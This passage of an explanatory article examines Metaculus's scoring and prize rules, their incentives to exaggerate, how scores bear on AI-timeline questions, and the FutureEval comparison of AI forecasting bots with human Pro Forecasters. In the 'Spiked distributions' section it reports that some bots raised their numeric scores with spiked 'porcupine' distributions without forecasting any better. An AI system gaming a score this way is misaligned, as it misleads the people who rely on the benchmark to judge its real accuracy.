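| Exponential of Peer, 30 questions | 31% | 65% | 3% |

The exponentials cut latecomers' prizes far too much, and cut good latecomers' prizes more than bad ones'. With a square, half the total always means a quarter of the prize. Another weakness of the Baseline score was that easy questions changed the prizes. If everyone says 99.9% to five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?", each forecaster gains about 500 Baseline points and no Peer points. That doubles the square for a forecaster who already had 1,200 Baseline points.

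Metaculus has since added question weights. A question normally has a weight of 1. Organisers can lower it when several questions in a tournament are closely related, as those in a group often are, so that one piece of luck doesn't count several times. Tournaments ending after 1 June 2025 pay no prize below $50, and the money that would have gone to smaller prizes goes to forecasters with higher scores.

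### Exaggeration near zero

Squaring the total brings back some of the incentive to exaggerate that the 2021 rule had created. Suppose that a forecaster believes p, reports q, and will finish the tournament with a total of A if the answer is Yes and B if it is No. If the other players' results stay fixed and both totals are positive, the forecaster wants to maximise pA² + (1 − p)B², and the slope of this expression is zero where

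q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × A/B

An honest forecaster would report odds of p/(1 − p). The extra factor A/B is larger than 1 for anyone who favours Yes more strongly than the others do, so the formula's odds overstate that forecaster's belief in Yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* cites a general lemma by Lindley that a proper score stops being proper if one outcome counts for more than another. Here each outcome is weighted by the total the forecaster would have after it.

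The distortion depends on how many points the forecaster has from other questions. In the table, the forecaster believes Yes is 80% likely, and the geometric mean of the others' forecasts is 50% for both Yes and No.

| Total from other questions | Best report | Gain in expected take over reporting 80% |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 82% | 0.03% |
| +400 | 87% | 0.6% |
| +200 | 99.9% | 13% |

For the forecaster with +1,000, A and B are nearly equal, so forecasting honestly barely lowers the expected prize. For the one with +200, a wrong forecast at 99.9% would bring the total down to −421, but the prize can't go below zero, so most of that loss wouldn't reduce it. The extreme forecast lowers the expected Peer score on the question from +19 to −69 but still raises the expected prize. In this example, extreme forecasts raise the expected prize for forecasters with totals below about +350.

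In its 2024 explanation, Metaculus acknowledged that forecasters with scores near zero "might win a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating their forecasts, but called this an edge case that people could safely ignore. It described the rule as effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions. In its current explanation, Metaculus says only that the rule is "essentially proper".

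Metaculus is right that little money is at stake. On one of its leaderboards for AI forecasters, it paid $7,685 for a total of 2,055 and $117 for a total of 254. On the same scale, the exaggeration in the table would be worth about $12 to the forecaster with +200 and about 60 cents to the one with +1,000. But the problem concerns more people than "edge case" suggests. The median Peer score on yes-or-no questions was +2 in November 2023, and at that rate a forecaster needs a hundred questions to reach +200. The $50 minimum makes the problem slightly worse, because an honest forecaster who started with +200 and was wrong would now receive nothing instead of about $21. The Community Prediction has some protection because it is a median, which doesn't move much when a few people on one side of it become more extreme.

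### Copying, choosing questions and updating

When Metaculus announced the new scores, a reader objected that anyone could collect endless Baseline points by copying the Community Prediction on every question. Metaculus agreed that this would produce a high Baseline Accuracy, but said that hidden periods help somewhat, that it was watching for the behaviour, and that it was considering accuracy measures that leave out forecasts at or very near the Community Prediction. A copier can also expect a positive Peer score, since the Community Prediction usually has one, and in a tournament a positive total earns money. Under Metaculus's current competition rules, however, the median-copying bot of 2021 couldn't win prizes unless a tournament specifically allowed bots, and a person may enter only once.

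Peer Accuracy has a different weakness because it is an average. A forecaster who averages +20 lowers that average by answering a question on which they expect only +10, even though the answer would improve the Community Prediction. The same reader pointed out that someone who researches one subject deeply and guesses casually at others will look worse because of the guesses. In 2023 Metaculus proposed letting users exclude a question from their average if they decided to do so before their first forecast on it. Metaculus hasn't adopted this proposal for medals, since the current rules count every public question in the period. Another 2023 proposal, dividing by coverage, fixed the penalty for joining late but doesn't encourage forecasters to answer questions on which they expect to score below their average.

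The remaining two proposals addressed the complaint that time averaging rewards people who constantly update. One was a leaderboard that scored only the forecast standing at the end of the hidden period. Metaculus has adopted this idea in some tournaments, though not for Peer Accuracy medals. It uses spot scores, which are any of its scores taken at a single moment. Unless a tournament sets another time, that moment is when the Community Prediction appears, so forecasters can't copy it and don't need to follow the news afterwards. The other proposal would have scored the forecast standing a tenth of the way through a question's life, when the Community Prediction might already be visible. It doesn't appear in Metaculus's current rules.

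However, a spot score gives forecasters no reason to keep their forecasts up to date, and Metaculus aims to offer the public up-to-date forecasts. The Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year, still awards its forecasting prizes on time-averaged scores, as Metaculus explained when it launched the series. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* describes a compromise in which a snapshot of all forecasts on 17 January determined the ranking and the division of $10,000, while later updates counted only towards Metaculus's leaderboards.

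## How the scores bear on questions about AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a date question that about 1,900 people have answered. Its terms, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, require a single AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions and average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, among other conditions. Since one system has to do all of this, the question could stay open long after AI outperforms people at most intellectual work. A companion question sets a lower standard, which Metaculus calls "weakly general" AI.

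The forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI both moved later and then earlier again. The median date for general AI was April 2030 in early 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026. For weakly general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median of December 2026 in late 2024, and Metaculus reported June 2028 in June 2026. Sometime between July and October 2026, when both questions were still open, Metaculus showed medians of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

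Even an excellent forecast earns little on such a question if AI arrives early, because truncation counts the remaining years as zero. On a question scheduled for 40 years that resolves after 6, a forecaster who held a steady +100 gets 100 × 6/40, or +15. In early 2025, the general AI question was scheduled to close on 24 December 2199, 179 years after it opened. With that close, a steady +100 would average about +6 if general AI arrived in November 2030. This gives people who want points a reason to spend their time on shorter questions, though it doesn't bias the forecast.

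### When the value of a score depends on the answer

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if a point is worth the same to the forecaster whichever outcome earns it. Suppose that a forecaster gives outcome i a probability pᵢ, and that a point received in that outcome is worth wᵢ to them. They then choose their reports qᵢ to maximise the sum of wᵢpᵢ ln qᵢ. This is the ordinary log score problem with wᵢpᵢ in place of pᵢ, so the best report is proportional to wᵢpᵢ:

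qᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

A forecaster who believes that general AI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, and who values later scores half as much, does best by reporting 0.30/(0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70), or 46%. Mortality also favors forecasting an earlier arrival on a question that may run until 2199, because nobody forecasting today will live to receive a score for an arrival in the late 22nd century.

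The prospect of catastrophe instead gives forecasters a reason to report lower probabilities. A forecaster may think that general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, made up of a 30% chance that people survive it and a 20% chance that it kills everyone before Metaculus can award any points. Since the fatal outcomes can't affect the forecaster's score, the best report leaves them out and is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. On a question about extinction itself, forecasters can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so they do best to enter the minimum of 0.1%, whatever they believe.

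It is hard to tell from the forecasts whether people behave this way. *Time preference effects in forecasting* looks for impatience in the calibration of resolved questions, a method that can't yet be applied to the two general AI questions. A median of 2030 could be an honest belief, or a later one that impatience has moved forward. Another Metaculus question, on whether humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives, offers a small clue. Metaculus showed a Community Prediction of 1% from 168 forecasters. The minimum forecast is 0.1%, so many of them weren't simply maximising their points. But honesty would lose them few points, because if humans survive, a forecast of 1% earns only 1.3 fewer Baseline points than one of 0.1%.

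### Benchmarks and the pace of progress

Questions about AI capabilities often have numeric answers and resolve within a year or two. For example, Metaculus has asked what the highest score any system achieves before 2027 will be on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. On a question with closed bounds, a density of 0.05 at the outcome gives a Baseline score of −150, 0.5 gives −35 and 3 gives +55.

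These figures make it expensive to be too sure about the pace of progress. Suppose that two forecasters both expect a score of 50 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100. One draws a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, and the other a wide one with a standard deviation of 20. With the platform's thin uniform layer included, their Baseline scores are:

| Actual benchmark score | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
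|---|---|---|
| 50 | +80 | +35 |
| 60 | +41 | +29 |
| 80 | −212 | −21 |

The narrow curve scores 45 points higher than the wider one if progress matches their central estimates, but 191 points lower if progress is much faster, even though the two central estimates would be equally wrong.

Metaculus found this kind of overconfidence in its own record. In 2023, it studied its forecasts on AI and compared the Community Prediction with the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records and then made the result more extreme. The two did about equally well on numeric and date questions by CRPS, but the Metaculus Prediction did worse by the log score. In a reply to a reader, Metaculus explained that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that making it more extreme had worsened the results. CRPS limits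 the penalty for such errors, which can be very large under the log score.

The study covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric or date questions that had resolved by then. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. It had a CRPS of 0.096 on the numeric and date questions, compared with 0.172 for a flat curve. Metaculus was answering critics who had called its AI forecasts "near chance" based on a smaller sample with a Brier score of 0.237. It pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average on questions with about a 30% to 70% chance of Yes. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have done worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

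Those simulations treated the questions as independent, and AI questions often aren't. Faster progress can raise benchmark scores, bring forward product releases and increase investment all at once, so a forecaster who leans towards fast progress tends to win or lose on many questions together. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

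independent questions as evidence of skill. With a correlation of 0.3, forty questions are worth about 3.1 independent ones, and four hundred are worth about 3.3. The top of an AI leaderboard may therefore show mainly who leaned the right way on the pace of progress. Question weights help when a few questions share one cause, but they can't create independent evidence when most of a tournament depends on the same trend.

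AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have done well if read as predictions for six to 18 months. These groups aren't the Metaculus community, so the review is only indirect evidence about the Community Prediction. It does suggest that the 2023 results are a poor guide to how well forecasters have predicted progress since then. It doesn't settle who will be right next, because 18 months of surprisingly fast progress is closer to one observation than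 to many.

Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that a week before a proof appeared in November 2026, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecasting platform. On Metaculus, two people with a median of 2035 could have scored very differently, because the log score depends only on the height of each person's curve around November 2026.

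### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus also uses its scores to measure how well AI systems forecast. Its benchmark, *FutureEval* (formerly AI Benchmarking), has three parts. Metaculus runs major AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and ranks the models. It holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers, with $175,000 in prizes a year. It also pays Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records and clear explanations, to answer some of the tournament questions as a human comparison.

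The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. According to Metaculus, a new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half, and only the forecast standing at the close counted. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions and had three days for each. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see the forecasts or the discussion. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared ones wouldn't help a bot get picked. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and the average curve for numeric ones.

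Ordinary Peer scores wouldn't have been enough for this comparison, because they depend on the opposition. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 against other bots, while the Community Prediction averages 14.8 against Metaculus's human users, and neither figure shows which would beat the other. Metaculus therefore uses a head-to-head score, a spot Peer score between only two participants:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's forecast / Pro team's forecast)

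Dividing the score by 100 and taking the exponential turns it back into a ratio. The last column of the table gives the bot team's typical probability for the actual outcome as a percentage of the Pro team's. The percentages are approximate because, on numeric questions, the ratio compares the heights of two curves and Metaculus seems to halve its logarithm.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
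|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to +6 | 99.7% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. When the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 49% in the second quarter of 2025 and 59.8% by the summer of 2026. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784), so nearly all of the measured improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The summer interval is still consistent with a modest lead for either the Pros or the bots.

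Very different patterns of results can produce the same average ratio. The bots' deficit in the second quarter of 2025 added up to about 1,860 points over 93 questions. Five questions on which the Pros gave 40% to the right answer and the bots gave 1% would account for almost all of it. In spring 2026 the total deficit was only 124 points, which a single question could produce if the Pros gave 70% to the right answer and the bots gave 20%. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average score was close to level. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

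Bot makers have adapted to the steep penalty for confident mistakes. In a review of its research up to May 2026, Metaculus reports that 38% of the prize winners it surveyed after the autumn 2025 tournament capped their bots' most extreme forecasts, and that those who did tended to score higher than the other winners. One developer lost 80 points on one question because the bot confused the units.

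### Spiked distributions

Some bots also raised their numeric scores without forecasting any better. Metaculus launched some questions about counts, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, as continuous questions, even though the answers can only be whole numbers. The log score then depended on the height of the curve at the answer, so a bot could raise its score by putting all its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Halving the width of each spike doubles its height and raises the Baseline score by 35 points, without changing how likely the bot considers each number. In practice, only bots could do this, because they submit their curves through a programming interface, while people have to shape theirs by clicking on a screen.

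Metaculus remedies this by converting these questions to its discrete type, which scores the probability of the correct value instead of the height of a curve. Forecasters then gain nothing from spikes, because each whole number has just one probability. The remedy works only if somebody notices the problem, and Metaculus designed the discrete type for questions with at most about 200 possible answers. The platform also gives bots some protection from their worst mistakes by rejecting numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range. In spring 2026 the bot team beat the Pros on numeric questions by an average of 3.47 points and lost on the other types, but there were too few questions of each type to conclude much from the difference.

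### How close the bots are

The Pros look stronger in individual rankings than in team scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the shared questions. In summer only four did, as Wilson reports, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts helped the bots in spring, when the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding weak bots undid the benefit, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

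Other comparisons also point to a small gap. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026, while the tournament was still running. De Neufville works with a company that enters such agents, and describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. More systematic evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two were probably level. An extrapolation from the institute's October 2025 data had predicted parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

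Many earlier claims of parity relied on backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. Metaculus distrusts backtests because the answers can leak into the model's training data or search results. FutureEval avoids this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its Pros, also use language models, so FutureEval doesn't compare AI with unaided people.
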